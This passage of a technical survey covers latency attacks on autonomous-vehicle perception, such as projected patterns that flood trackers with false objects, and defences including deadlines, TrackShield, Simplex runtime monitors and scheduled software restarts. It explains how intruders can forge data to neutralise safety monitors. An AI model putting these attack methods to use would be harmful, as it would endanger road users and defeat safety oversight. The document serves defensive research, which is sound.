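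The small steering deviation doesn't show that denial of service is harmless. At 30 pictures a second, a 75% drop leaves one picture every 133 milliseconds. The test car moved at most 27 centimetres in that time, while a car at 50 km/h would move 1.9 metres. The measure also compares each steering command with the average command in normal driving, so an ordinary command that comes too late adds little to the deviation. The researchers didn't measure collisions or lane departures.

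The ten-step deceptive pictures slowed the car for a different reason. The attacker's program calculated them on the car's own computer, which left too little capacity for driving. The attack was meant to corrupt the steering, but it also caused a denial of service.

Gu and colleagues describe CP-FREEZER, an attack on cars that pool their sensor data by radio. Malicious messages from another vehicle raised processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and every attempt on a real vehicle testbed succeeded.

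*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured a tracker attack called SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer suited to robots and vehicles. The tracker's list grew from about 20 objects to 1,678, and its processing time per picture rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. For the slowest 1% of pictures, perception as a whole took at least 190.9 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time, which could matter in a close call but is far less than 35 metres.

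### Tests in simulators

Crash rates come almost entirely from simulators. Chen and colleagues connected a driving simulator to a traffic simulator and gave the car a detector called Pix2Seq, which lists the objects it finds one after another until it produces an end marker. A sticker in the camera's view suppressed the end marker, so the list kept growing. Processing time rose from about 0.1 to 3.2 seconds per picture. In 40 seconds of driving, the detector could process about 12 pictures instead of 400.

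The car crashed into the vehicle ahead in all 40 attacked runs and in none of the normal ones. In a separate test, it drove through a red light. The attack also falsified what the detector reported, so delay wasn't the only possible cause of the crashes. Pix2Seq is an unusual choice, since driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo typically use faster detectors that don't produce an open-ended list. The researchers left defences to future work, so nothing intervened when the car's information became outdated.

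In SlowPerception, Ma and colleagues used a projector costing about $500 to cast patterns onto surfaces in a university car park, and filmed them from the position of a passing car. They then ran the footage through perception software on three desktop or server computers. The software detected false objects of varying shapes in the patterns, and its tracker kept adding them to its list as new objects. Delays ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, and 99% of the delay came from the tracker.

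The researchers estimated the consequences for moving cars by adding the delay to simulated cars travelling at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), not by using the projector on a real moving car. They used the fastest of their three trackers, for which the attack caused a delay of about 0.9 seconds rather than 2.5. The cars crashed or ran a stop sign in 58 of 60 runs. Two older attacks, which caused delays of 0.3 seconds or less, led to only 2 failures in 120 runs. In these scenarios, the delay became dangerous somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds.

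Most of the false objects stayed on the tracker's internal list and never reached the controller. This made the attack more dangerous, because a controller that receives dozens of false vehicles may well stop the car before it hits a real one.

Later papers report longer delays, up to 8.1 seconds in one attack that used a projector. However, Gu and colleagues describe a wide gap between digital results and reliable physical attacks, and none of the perception attacks they list was fully tested on the road.

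### Filtering the pictures

An obvious defence is to filter each picture before it reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues found that some filters, such as blurring, cut the tracker's list to around 500 objects. But when the attacker designed the pattern with the filter in mind, the list grew back to nearly its former size. Stronger filters stopped even these attacks but made the detector much less accurate on ordinary pictures.

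The defences below don't have to recognize an attack. They limit how much time or work perception can use, whatever the cause.

### Deadlines and watchdog timers

A deadline makes the software drop any image it hasn't finished processing in time. A watchdog timer restarts a program that has stopped responding. Both turn a late result into a missing one, without making perception faster. The car can then use the kind of monitor described in the next section to detect the missing result and hand control to a fallback.

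When a car abandons a picture, it loses the information in that picture. Losing one picture in thirty hardly matters. But under a steady attack every picture may miss the deadline, and a car that abandons them all is blind. If restarting took two seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres with no new information, and an attacker could trigger another restart as soon as the first ended.

When a queue is overloaded, the software can discard the oldest pictures and process only the newest. In the earlier example, this would remove the six-second wait, but the car would still use only 10 of every 30 pictures.

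Nguyen and colleagues recommend all these measures but tested none of them. The closest measurement in the survey comes from a chain of several models, not a car. In that system, short queues and similar limits led either to a collapse in the number of inputs processed or to the loss of 96.7% of the data.

### Limits on the number of objects

Because a road scene contains a limited number of cars and people, the software can cap how many objects it processes. The cap saves time only if it applies before the slow step, non-maximum suppression. One popular family of detectors reports at most 300 objects by default, but it applies this cap after non-maximum suppression has compared all the boxes. In the independent evaluation mentioned above, lowering the cap to 10 reduced the number of objects reported during an attack to between 6 and 8, close to the normal number for the test pictures, but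 didn't reduce the work of non-maximum suppression. On a busy street, a cap of 10 would also discard real pedestrians.

TrackShield works inside the tracker and limits how many known objects and new detections the tracker compares. When the numbers look abnormal, it also makes the tracker add new objects more slowly and delete doubtful ones. On the Jetson computer, this cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds and the share of pictures that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%.

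TrackShield adds only about 1 millisecond per picture and, when there is no attack, lowers the tracking accuracy score by only 1.06 points, from 57.19. The score counts missed objects, false objects and mix-ups between objects. The most aggressive setting lowers it to 14.70, so an operator who chooses that setting out of too much worry about attacks can reduce accuracy nearly as much as an attacker can.

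These figures are for recorded video and an attack that wasn't redesigned to get around the defence. TrackShield also doesn't restore accuracy during an attack, which had reduced the score to 1.08. The car gets its results on time, but they may be close to useless, so it still needs a fallback. TrackShield's limits also cover only one stage. A different tracker also compares the appearance of objects. Under attack, that comparison alone took 10.85 seconds, and TrackShield's limits apply too late to prevent the delay.

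Limiting the number of detections can do more harm than the attack it defends against. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on trackers that use the output of newer detectors. With a faint pattern, the attack slowed perception by 8–17% in the tests of the defence. A limit on detections reduced the slowdown to 1–3%, but it let through only 42–67% of the detections in ordinary pictures. Since a faint pattern hadn't caused any missed deadlines at 30 pictures a second, a designer facing only this attack would do better without the limit.

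### Reserved computing time

The car's operating system can reserve part of the processor for perception. This works against an intruder who floods the computer with unrelated tasks. It does much less against pictures that create extra work for perception, because that work can use up the reserved part.

Engineers normally reserve enough computing capacity for the longest time a program could need, but if they measure that time on ordinary pictures, an attacker can make the program run longer. Reserving enough to cover the attack as well would be expensive. Cutting the 190.9 milliseconds measured on the Jetson to 50 would require a computer almost four times as fast, and cutting SlowPerception's 2.5 seconds to 0.1 would require one 25 times as fast. Most of that capacity would be unused on every normal trip.

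These calculations are rough, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much reserved time helps or hurts a car under attack. Guarantees are also hard to give on GPUs, because programs compete for memory and the chip changes its own speed.

### A smaller backup model

When the main detector is too slow, the car can switch to a smaller one that needs less computation. The smaller detector is less accurate, and keeping it ready takes up memory all the time. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off in a car under a latency attack either. The nearest figures come from the device-and-cloud system in the first section, where relying more on the small model lowered estimated accuracy by about four percentage points.

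Using smaller pictures is a simpler version of the same idea. In one test that Gu and colleagues report, this cut the time an attacked detector spent on non-maximum suppression by 90%. They give no figure for the accuracy lost, but distant pedestrians are harder to detect in a smaller picture.

Whether a backup model escapes the attack depends on how different it is from the main model and what the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues designed a pattern against one detector, YOLOv5, and it raised perception time to 4.1 seconds. With the older YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, the same pattern left perception time at 0.03 seconds or less. But a pattern designed against all three detectors raised it to between 3.1 and 7.0 seconds, whichever one was in use. These tests used digitally altered pictures, so a pattern shown by a projector might slow perception less.

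The backup also needs a tracker. If it shares one with the main detector, it inherits a list of thousands of false objects, and a faster detector makes little difference when the tracker causes 99% of the delay. The car could clear the list when it switches, but it would also lose track of real vehicles and pedestrians, and would need several new pictures to work out how they were moving.

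## Switching from a learned controller to a simple one: the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, calculates when to switch from a complicated controller to a simple one. The complicated controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still keep the machine safe after whatever the complicated one does next. Engineers then have to prove only the simple parts correct. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same design for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

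The design has three parts. The high-performance controller, today often a neural network, does the job well but is too complex for anyone to prove safe. The fallback performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. The monitor chooses between them, typically many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates what state the machine would be in one step later if it carried out the command.
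3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. If it could not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because machines have momentum. A car driving towards a wall at 50 km/h hasn't hit anything when it is one metre away, but by then no controller can prevent the crash.

### The recoverable region

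The states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe make up the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. Their example is a fallback that simply brakes as hard as it can. Let v be the speed, a the strongest deceleration and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. The state is recoverable if

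v²/(2a) < d

The car from the previous section, braking at 7 metres per second squared from 50 km/h, needs about 14 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 1.4 metres between checks, so the fallback has to take over about 15 metres from the obstacle.

A designer who doesn't know whether the road will be wet might assume a deceleration of only 3.5 m/s². The calculated stopping distance then doubles, and the monitor switches to the simple controller at 29 metres, which is 14 metres too early on a dry road. The car brakes, although the learned controller might have used those 14 metres to steer around a parked van.

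The same cautious assumption also lowers the permitted speed. With 20 metres of clear road ahead, the formula allows about 60 km/h if the brakes deliver 7 m/s² and about 43 km/h if they deliver 3.5 m/s². Halving the assumed deceleration always lowers the permitted speed by 29%, because that speed is proportional to the square root of the deceleration.

If the estimated region is too large, the monitor switches too late to prevent a crash, whereas a region that is too small only reduces performance by making the monitor switch too early. Designers therefore err towards small regions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, treat the resulting premature switches as the main practical weakness of Simplex.

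### Returning control to the AI

In the original design, a premature switch hurt performance especially badly because the learned controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, returns control to the learned controller automatically. It also retrains the neural network while the fallback is in control, penalizing it for commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

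The researchers tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needed 0.41 metres of clear space to stay recoverable. The monitor returned control to the learned controller only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances kept the rover from repeatedly switching controllers.

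The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs, the fallback was in control for about 16 seconds on average, longer than a typical complete run of 14 seconds. The fallback had to brake to a standstill, turn in a random safe direction and drive on until there was enough space.

Retraining made such switches rarer. The researchers ran the network on its own from 1,000 starting points, before and after about 71,000 training updates. It left the recoverable region in 100 runs before the updates and 8 after, and it reached the target in 865 runs before and 970 after. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings.

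The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because it can't remove insulin already in the body. This weak fallback makes the recoverable region smaller, since the monitor has to intervene before an overdose. The researchers deliberately undertrained the first network, and it left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs, but after retraining it stayed inside the region in every run.

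### Blending the two controllers

A sudden switch can itself do harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute when its controllers change over, which can make the patient dizzy. Its method replaces the switch with a weighted average of both controllers' commands. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, adjusts the weights during operation, whereas in ordinary Simplex they are always 1 and 0.

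In an indoor test, a small remote-controlled car left the track 60% less often with blending than with the neural network alone, and it reached a higher speed of 0.4 metres per second. The 60% figure is not a comparison with a hard switch. Blending suits only systems that can tolerate an occasional violation, such as a wheel over the line.

Jäger and colleagues point out that averaging the two controllers' commands is also hard to prove safe, because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into the tree.

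### Checking each plan during operation

Proving in advance that a fallback is safe is difficult for complicated machines, and the proof often covers only a small region. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need this proof. Its monitor always stores one plan it has already checked. At each step, the fallback takes the learned controller's next command, adds a series of its own commands that should bring the machine to safety, and submits the whole plan to the monitor, which simulates it. If the machine would stay safe throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the monitor stores the new plan and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it continues with the plan already stored.

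The researchers proved that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided the first plan is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor could meet that condition by rejecting every plan, so they also proved that the learned controller stays in control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the fallback and monitor are as good as they can be.

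In the main test, simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards one another across a large circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart. The fallback used neural networks that other researchers had derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Adding the checks kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, and kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Adding the checks reduced this to 1,600 feet, and the aircraft made smaller detours.

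The monitor's checks take computing time. Checking seven robots took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough, but the aircraft simulation ran only 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If a check is late, the monitor falls back on its stored plan. This isn't dangerous, but it takes control away from the AI.

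### Fitting the region to the situation

Another way to avoid braking for a wet road on a dry day is to calculate the safe regions for both conditions in advance and choose between them while driving. Jäger and colleagues did something similar for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They calculated a safe region for each range of path curvature, and the monitor applied only the regions for the curves just ahead. They also gave the robot two fallbacks, one that could recover from a wider range of states and one that usually recovered faster.

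The researchers simulated 1,000 runs for each set-up and made the high-performance controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. With both fallbacks available, the monitor switched to one of them when the robot was 0.439 metres off its path on average. With only one available, it switched at 0.406 or 0.392 metres, depending on which one. The additional fallback therefore let the robot drift 8–12% further before the high-performance controller was replaced, and the robot always stayed within the one-metre limit.

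The real robot followed commands less precisely because its wheels slipped and its motors responded late, so the researchers had to make the monitor look further ahead. The table gives the largest distance from the path in their tests on circular tracks.

| Look-ahead | Faster fallback only | Wider-range fallback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 9.46 m | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | 1.69 m | 1.96 m |
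| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | 0.57 m | 0.58 m |

A look-ahead of 0.05 seconds was enough in simulation, but on the real robot only 0.75 seconds kept every set-up within a metre. At half a second, each fallback was safe on its own, but the combination that performed best in simulation exceeded the one-metre limit. Each result is based on a few dozen interventions at most, so small differences mean little. Still, the theoretical gain of a few centimetres was smaller than the error in the model of the robot.

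Simplex can also guard perception. An earlier design called Perception Simplex pairs learned perception with a simple detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can prove that this detector finds every obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the car brakes to a stop. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car also stops for things beside its path.

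Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the monitor use the lane boundaries that the learned system reports. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the accelerator. In a driving simulator, the researchers placed an obstacle just outside the car's lane and made the learned system miss it. Perception Simplex completed 1 of 10 runs, and the new design completed 7 of 10 with no collisions. The learned system alone completed all 10, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with about 15 for the new design.

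When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system on its own hit it every time. Both Simplex designs stopped in time, but neither finished the route. In a different simulator, the researchers sent the safety detector's data on the missed obstacle to the car's planner so that the car could change lanes early, and it completed 29 of 39 runs. They did not test the two improvements together.

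### When the fault is an intruder

These designs were all built for software bugs and bad outputs, but their basic logic also applies well to hacking. The monitor checks where a command would take the machine, so it doesn't matter whether a flipped memory bit, an odd picture or an intruder produced the command. The safety proof for Black-Box Simplex holds for any command the learned controller could send. If an intruder stops or slows the controller so that no command arrives, a time limit can trigger a switch to the stored plan.

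*S3A* (2012), which adapts Simplex to handle intruders, notes that the original design guards only against states that engineers have identified as unsafe beforehand. A hacked delivery robot can drive in circles or take a parcel to the wrong address without leaving its recoverable region.

Automatic return to the learned controller is also less useful when an intruder caused the switch. A neural network that made one mistake may well do better a minute later, but an intruder still has control and can force another switch as soon as the learned controller is back on. The machine stays safe but gets little done. The original rule that a person must turn the learned controller back on therefore has some merit against hacking, at least until someone has restored clean software. Retraining in the field is also vulnerable, because an intruder who controls the training data can teach the network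 new faults.

Tripping one monitor can make other controllers switch to their fallbacks too. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with separate controllers for planning and navigation. When the planner's fallback sends the rover back to a charging station, the navigation controller must also switch to its fallback, because only that fallback guarantees that the battery will last. An intruder who trips the planner's monitor therefore disables both learned controllers.

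The guarantee fails if the intruder reaches the monitor, the fallback or the brakes, or can forge the data the monitor uses. A fallback that only brakes can work without sensor data, but the monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If an intruder can add up to 10 metres to that distance, the designer can compensate by subtracting 10 metres from every reading. With 20 metres of clear road, this lowers the permitted speed from 60 to 43 km/h, the same loss as assuming a wet road. No margin is large enough if the intruder can set the reading to any value.

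This is why some of the newer improvements are risky against hackers. They make the monitor less cautious by giving it more information, which an intruder may be able to forge. Jäger and colleagues' monitor needs the curvature of the path ahead, so anyone who can alter the stored path can influence which safe region the monitor uses.

The calculations of Bansal and colleagues show the effect for lane data. Suppose the learned system gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong. Let w be the chance that wrong lanes alone cause an accident, m the chance that a missed obstacle does so when nothing intervenes, and r the chance that wrong lanes mislead the safety detector. The chance of an accident is

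- w with Perception Simplex
- w + mr − wmr with Synergistic Simplex
- w + m − wm with no safety detector

For ordinary faults, the researchers can argue that both errors rarely occur together. But in their test car, one neural network produced both outputs, so an intruder who controls it can falsify both at once. If the intruder places the false lanes so that they always mislead the detector, r equals 1. The second expression then equals the third, which means the safety detector adds no protection.

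### Putting the monitor on its own hardware

Many Simplex systems run the monitor and fallback as programs on the same computer as the AI. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) observe that even a program formally proven correct is then still vulnerable to errors in the operating system and processor. Their System-Level Simplex moves the critical parts onto separate hardware, so the fallback can take over even if the main computer fails completely.

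*An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* calls the result fail-operational because the machine keeps running with reduced function. The result would count as fail-degraded under the stricter definitions in the first section.

System-Level Simplex was designed for faults, but the same separation also keeps an intruder who has taken over the main computer out of the trusted parts. *S3A* builds on this by putting those parts on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The chip also monitors for signs of an intrusion, such as an unusual running time for the control program, and can act before the machine does anything dangerous.

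The timing check works best for simple, regular programs. If a control program always takes between 10 and 11 milliseconds, an intruder has little time to run extra code without being detected. A learned perception program might normally take from 20 to 100 milliseconds, depending on how dense the traffic is, so an intruder could run extra code while keeping the total time within the normal range.

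Separation mainly requires extra equipment and design work. The machine needs a second computing device, and preferably sensors that connect to it directly. *S3A* adds that designers have to plan for the separation from the start, which rules out many existing machines. The circuits on the chip must also be correct, and nobody should be able to change them while the machine is running. A chip with permanently fixed circuits would prevent such changes, but a mistake in the recoverable region would remain until someone replaced the chip.

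By contrast, the monitor adds little delay. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. The standing cost c in the decision rule from the first section is therefore close to zero. Nearly all the lost performance comes from switching to the fallback when the AI could have stayed in control.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

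Bansal and colleagues conclude that high performance and strong safety guarantees need not conflict. There is good evidence that they conflict less than early designs suggested. The four F-16s did not need to stay a mile apart, and a car does not need to stop for something in the next lane. In both cases the monitor imposed a restriction that a calculation or an existing measurement could show was unnecessary.

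But some uncertainty remains after every available measurement. Suppose a car's sensors can establish only that its brakes will slow it at between 5 and 7 metres per second squared. A monitor that guarantees a stop has to assume 5. Whenever the true figure is 7, the car drives about 15% slower than it safely could, and no switching rule can change that without giving up the guarantee. The delivery robot's longer look-ahead causes a loss of this kind. Such uncertainty also accounts for some of the extra seconds in Bansal and colleagues' test, where the learned system was faster partly because it exceeded the speed at which the safety detector could guarantee a stop.

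The risk of hacking calls for even more caution, because the uncertainty then includes anything an intruder can falsify. A designer can reasonably give the monitor lane data, road conditions and several fallbacks if the main worry is bugs, but may do better against intruders with a simpler monitor that has its own chip and a single dedicated sensor, even though it often brakes too early.

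## Control computers that restart on a schedule

Separate hardware keeps an intruder away from the fallback, but many machines have only one control computer. Software rejuvenation can protect a fallback on that same computer. The computer restarts at intervals and reloads its software from a trusted copy, whether or not anyone has detected an attack. An intruder may take over between restarts, but should never have enough time to cause physical damage.

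The idea comes from ordinary computing, where engineers in the 1990s proposed restarting long-running programs before accumulated errors made them fail. They could base the restart interval on the average time to failure. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) explain in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* that, to protect against an intruder, the interval has to depend on how long the machine stays safe after someone has taken control of it.

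Scheduled restarts work because physical systems have inertia. A warehouse takes hours to overheat, and a drone keeps moving for a moment without its controller. *FIRED* (2017), an early design of this kind, also relies on sensors. A drone that loses its record of its tilt in a restart can use its sensors to measure the tilt again, whereas a web server that restarts every second loses its users' requests.

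Because the restarts don't depend on a monitor recognizing an attack, false alarms can't trigger them and an attacker can't make them happen early. The main drawback is that the machine loses working time to restarts even if nobody ever attacks it.

### The restart cycle

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, describe a cycle with five steps:

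1. The computer restarts and loads its software from read-only memory. Its network and debugging connections stay off, so nobody can break in from outside.
2. A safety controller, which is a simple fallback like the one in Simplex, steadies the plant (the machine or process under control).
3. At the same time, another program calculates how long the computer can safely run before the next restart. If the plant is too close to danger for any running time to be safe, the safety controller stays in charge and the program tries again.
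4. The computer sends the running time to a protected timer, turns its connections back on and hands control to the mission software, which does the machine's actual job.
5. When the time is up, the timer forces a restart.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the secure execution interval, the period after each restart when the computer is running but cut off from outsiders.

The restart timer has to be somewhere an intruder can't change it. Abdi and colleagues used a separate, inexpensive microcontroller wired to the main computer's reset pin. After each restart, it accepts one message setting the time until the next restart and ignores any further messages, so even an intruder with full administrator rights can't postpone that restart. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a hypervisor for this, a small program that runs beneath the operating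 system and that engineers have verified separately.

### How long the computer can run

An intruder could take over as soon as the connections come back on. While the computer restarts, actuators such as motors and heaters keep following the last command they received, so a harmful command can stay in effect until the restart is complete. Both the running time and the restart time therefore count as time under the intruder's control.

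Let R be the running time and S the restart time. Let L be the shortest time in which any series of actuator commands could bring the plant to a state from which the safety controller can't save it. The timing condition is

R + S < L

and the mission software's share of the time, ignoring the secure execution interval, is

R/(R + S) < 1 − S/L

In an invented example, a drone hovers 14.1 metres above the ground, and its motors can lift twice its weight. An intruder switches them off. After 1.2 seconds the drone has fallen about 7.1 metres. At full thrust it slows down as quickly as it sped up, so it needs another 7.1 metres to stop. If switching off the motors is the worst the intruder can do, L is 1.2 seconds. A restart that takes 0.4 seconds leaves 0.8 seconds, or 67% of the time, for the mission software, and one that takes 0.1 seconds leaves 1.1 seconds, or 92%.

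The secure execution interval lowers these shares. If it lasts 0.2 seconds, a full cycle takes 1.4 seconds, and the mission software gets 57% or 79% of that time.

But an intruder might do worse than switch off the motors. If the drone could turn over instantly and thrust downwards, it would accelerate three times as fast, and L would fall to 0.49 seconds. With the slower restart, the mission software could then run only 18% of the time. L is also halved at a quarter of the height, and it is shorter still if the drone is already descending.

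Abdi and colleagues therefore recalculate the running time after every restart. For each proposed running time, their program calculates every state the plant could reach under any possible commands before the next restart ends. It then checks that none of these states is unsafe and that the safety controller could bring the plant back from all of them. The program tries a longer time if the proposed one passes and a shorter time if it fails.

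### Invariant sets

Calculating every reachable state during operation takes computing time. Romagnoli and colleagues do most of this work in advance with invariant sets. An invariant set is a group of states that the plant never leaves while a particular controller controls it. The recoverable region in the previous section is an example.

A marble in a bowl behaves in a similar way. If someone lets go of it halfway up the side, it rolls back and forth but never climbs above its starting height, because friction keeps reducing its energy. For a machine, engineers look for a quantity V that the safety controller always reduces, as friction reduces the marble's energy. V is 0 when the machine's position, speed and tilt are all on target, and grows as any of them moves away from it.

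The researchers define an outer set, where V is at most 1 and the machine is safe, and a much smaller inner set, where V is at most ε. The mission software takes over only when the machine is in the inner set. Its running time is short enough that no command can push V from ε past 1 before the restart ends. If V is above ε after the restart, the safety controller runs until it has brought V back down. Otherwise, the mission software can resume immediately.

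A smaller inner set lengthens L, because an intruder has to move the machine further to reach the outer boundary, but it also lengthens recovery. If the safety controller reduces V at a relative rate of at least γ per second, recovery takes at most ln(1/ε)/γ seconds. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises this bound by about 50%.

Designers can also lengthen L by restricting the commands that the mission software can give. The two 2018 drone designs limit the mission software to 0.5% of the turning force that the motors can produce, while the safety controller can use all of it. The limit slows an attack but also makes the drone sluggish in normal flight. Neither simulation included wind, which could well be a problem for a drone with so little turning force.

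### Results on helicopters, drones and heating

The table compares the tests in these papers. The running times in the first five rows come from the researchers' safety calculations, and those for the warehouse and the helicopter are maximums. The running times for the engine and the quadcopter come from the shortest interval between restarts that each machine tolerated.

| Machine | Type of test | Restart time | Running time | Mission software's share |
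|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse heating | Real computer, simulated building | 10 s (assumed) | 6,235 s | 99.9% |
| Bench-top helicopter | Real | 0.39 s | 1.23 s | 64.3% on average |
| Hovering drone | Simulated | 0.1 s | 0.27 s | 73% |
| Drone following a route | Simulated | 0.03 s | 0.15 s | 83% |
| Drone that estimates its own position | Simulated | 0.01 s | 0.2 s | 10% |
| Motorcycle engine | Real | 0.02 s | 0.105 s | 84% |
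| Quadcopter | Real | 0.003 s | About 1 s | 99.7% |

The first two rows show how much the speed of the plant affects how often the computer must restart. Abdi and colleagues made the warehouse controller switch on both heaters immediately after the secure interval, with the room at 25°C and the outside air at 45°C. The computer restarted before the room reached the 30°C limit, and the safety controller cooled the room down. The helicopter could hit the surface below it within seconds, so its computer had to restart much more often.

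We can apply the decision rule from the first section to both. Suppose the score is the percentage of time that the mission software runs, so a machine without scheduled restarts scores 100 when nobody attacks it. A protected machine under attack scores 0, and an unprotected machine that fails scores −10,000. Restarts are then worth using on the helicopter if it would otherwise be under attack for at least 31 hours a year. For the warehouse, the threshold is about five minutes a year.

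Abdi and colleagues tried three attacks on the helicopter. One stopped the mission software at a random moment, another replaced the sensor readings inside the computer with false ones, and the third turned off the fans immediately after every secure interval. The helicopter never hit the surface, but during the third attack it made no progress on its route because the safety controller spent all its time undoing the damage. Scheduled restarts can therefore protect a machine from a crash while still letting a persistent attacker keep it from doing its job.

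The simulated drone following a route had to move 2 metres sideways and 2 metres up. An attack shut off its propellers on the way. After the next restart, the safety controller brought the drone back towards its last target point, and it then continued along the route. The hypervisor also authenticated each new target point, so an intruder on the drone's computer couldn't redirect the drone with a fake one. Romagnoli and colleagues show the flight path in graphs but don't report an average tracking error, with or without the attack.

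Both 2018 simulations assumed that the controller knew the drone's exact position and speed. A real drone has to estimate them from noisy measurements, and reloading a clean copy of the software also brings back an old estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation*, Chen, Mitsopoulos and Romagnoli (2023) allowed 1.7 seconds after each restart for the estimate to settle. Each cycle took 1.91 seconds, and the drone spent only 0.2 seconds of that in mission mode. It kept flying for the rest of the cycle but couldn't communicate. Faster restarts would hardly help, because the restart itself took only 0.01 seconds.

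### Restarts without a guarantee

The engine and quadcopter tests come from FIRED, which looked for the shortest interval between restarts that a machine could tolerate. FIRED didn't calculate how quickly an intruder could destroy the machine, and it assumed that an intruder would want to keep control of the machine rather than wreck it.

The engine kept running when its controller restarted every 125 milliseconds. After each restart, the controller needed about 39 milliseconds to work out the engine's position in its cycle again, so it was fully settled only about 53% of the time.

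The quadcopter's computer normally took 1.5 seconds to restart, and the quadcopter often crashed. The researchers therefore saved a snapshot of the computer's memory after start-up and restored that instead, which took 3 milliseconds. The quadcopter then flew steadily with one restart a second. With two restarts a second, most of the 20 students who watched videos of the flights could see it wobble.

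Short restart intervals can stop an intruder from making lasting changes. Erasing and rewriting one block of permanent memory on these computers takes about 0.67 seconds, so an engine controller that restarts every eighth of a second doesn't leave enough time. A quadcopter that restarts once a second does leave enough time, but its snapshot is in a locked part of memory. In wind from a set of fans, the quadcopter was steadier when it restarted every 8 seconds, but an intruder would then have eight times as long between restarts.

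FIRED also estimates the effect on a car's brakes, without testing it on a car. Restarts would reduce deceleration by 9–14%, adding 1.2 to 1.9 metres to a stopping distance of about 12 metres from 50 km/h. FIRED describes this as acceptable because brakes differ by more than that between car models, and drivers adjust. Drivers may be able to adjust during ordinary braking, but a driver who is already braking as hard as possible for a pedestrian can't.

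### Learned controllers and loading times

Little has been published on scheduled restarts for learned controllers. In the 2023 drone study, a neural network chose how far ahead to place the next target point about every two seconds, within fixed limits, and an ordinary controller flew the drone. The network cut the flight time from 116 to 106 seconds by using more of the safety margin. In mission mode, V rose to about 90% of its permitted maximum, compared with 75% for the conventional method. Both flights were very slow, covering only 7 metres, and the researchers didn't simulate an attack.

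*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to perception. The car runs several different models side by side, and reloading them keeps healthy models in the majority. Wen's *Enhancing System Reliability via Multi-Version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation* describes a version that reloads models at set times in a driving simulator. Running several models takes a lot of computing power. With three models, reloading one leaves two, and if one of those is corrupted the vote is tied, so a car needs four models to outvote one corrupted model while another reloads.

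Large models also take a long time to load. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, and reading it from a drive at 2 GB per second takes 7 seconds. If the drone in the earlier example needed this model to fly, its restart would take far longer than the 1.2-second limit, and no running time would be safe.

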